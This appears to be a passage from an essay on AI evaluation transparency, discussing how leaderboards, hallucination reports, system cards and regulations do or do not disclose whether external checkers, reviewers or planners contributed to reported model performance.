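*AI Agents That Matter* recommends that websites ranking AI systems use the same method for every result in a ranking. It criticises PapersWithCode, a site that collected benchmark results, for listing models and agents together even though developers had tested them differently. It also recommends that tests meant for buyers report costs and the amount of text processed. These rules would expose many unfair comparisons, but they don't specifically require developers to disclose a checker.

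Liu and colleagues propose that reports of hallucination rates should at least state how much of the truth the model could access. This would reveal a search tool, but not necessarily a checker that blocks answers after the model has written them.

ARC Prize's policy requires each result to name the setup used, which shows what was counted as part of the system, but the policy covers only ARC Prize's own tests. Pieces' settlement requires the company to explain how it calculates its metrics, which should reveal any checker, but the settlement binds only Pieces. The EU's accuracy rule applies to the whole high-risk system, so the rule itself sets the boundary.

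Developers have more choice about what their figures cover in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and safeguards. Despite the name, a system card may report figures for the language model alone or for a larger system. Reporting can vary even within one document. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives misconduct rates with and without the external reviewer, but only one figure for the internal hallucination benchmark.

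A report that discloses a model's use of tools may still not say which part of the system solved the problem. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), language models solved Sokoban puzzles with the help of a conventional planner. People had written and verified the rules of the game in a formal language. The model only described each puzzle in that language, and the planner found the moves. In the LLM-Modulo design, by contrast, the language model finds the plan and other software checks it. If a report calls both "a language model with external tools", readers can't tell that only the second tests whether the model can plan.
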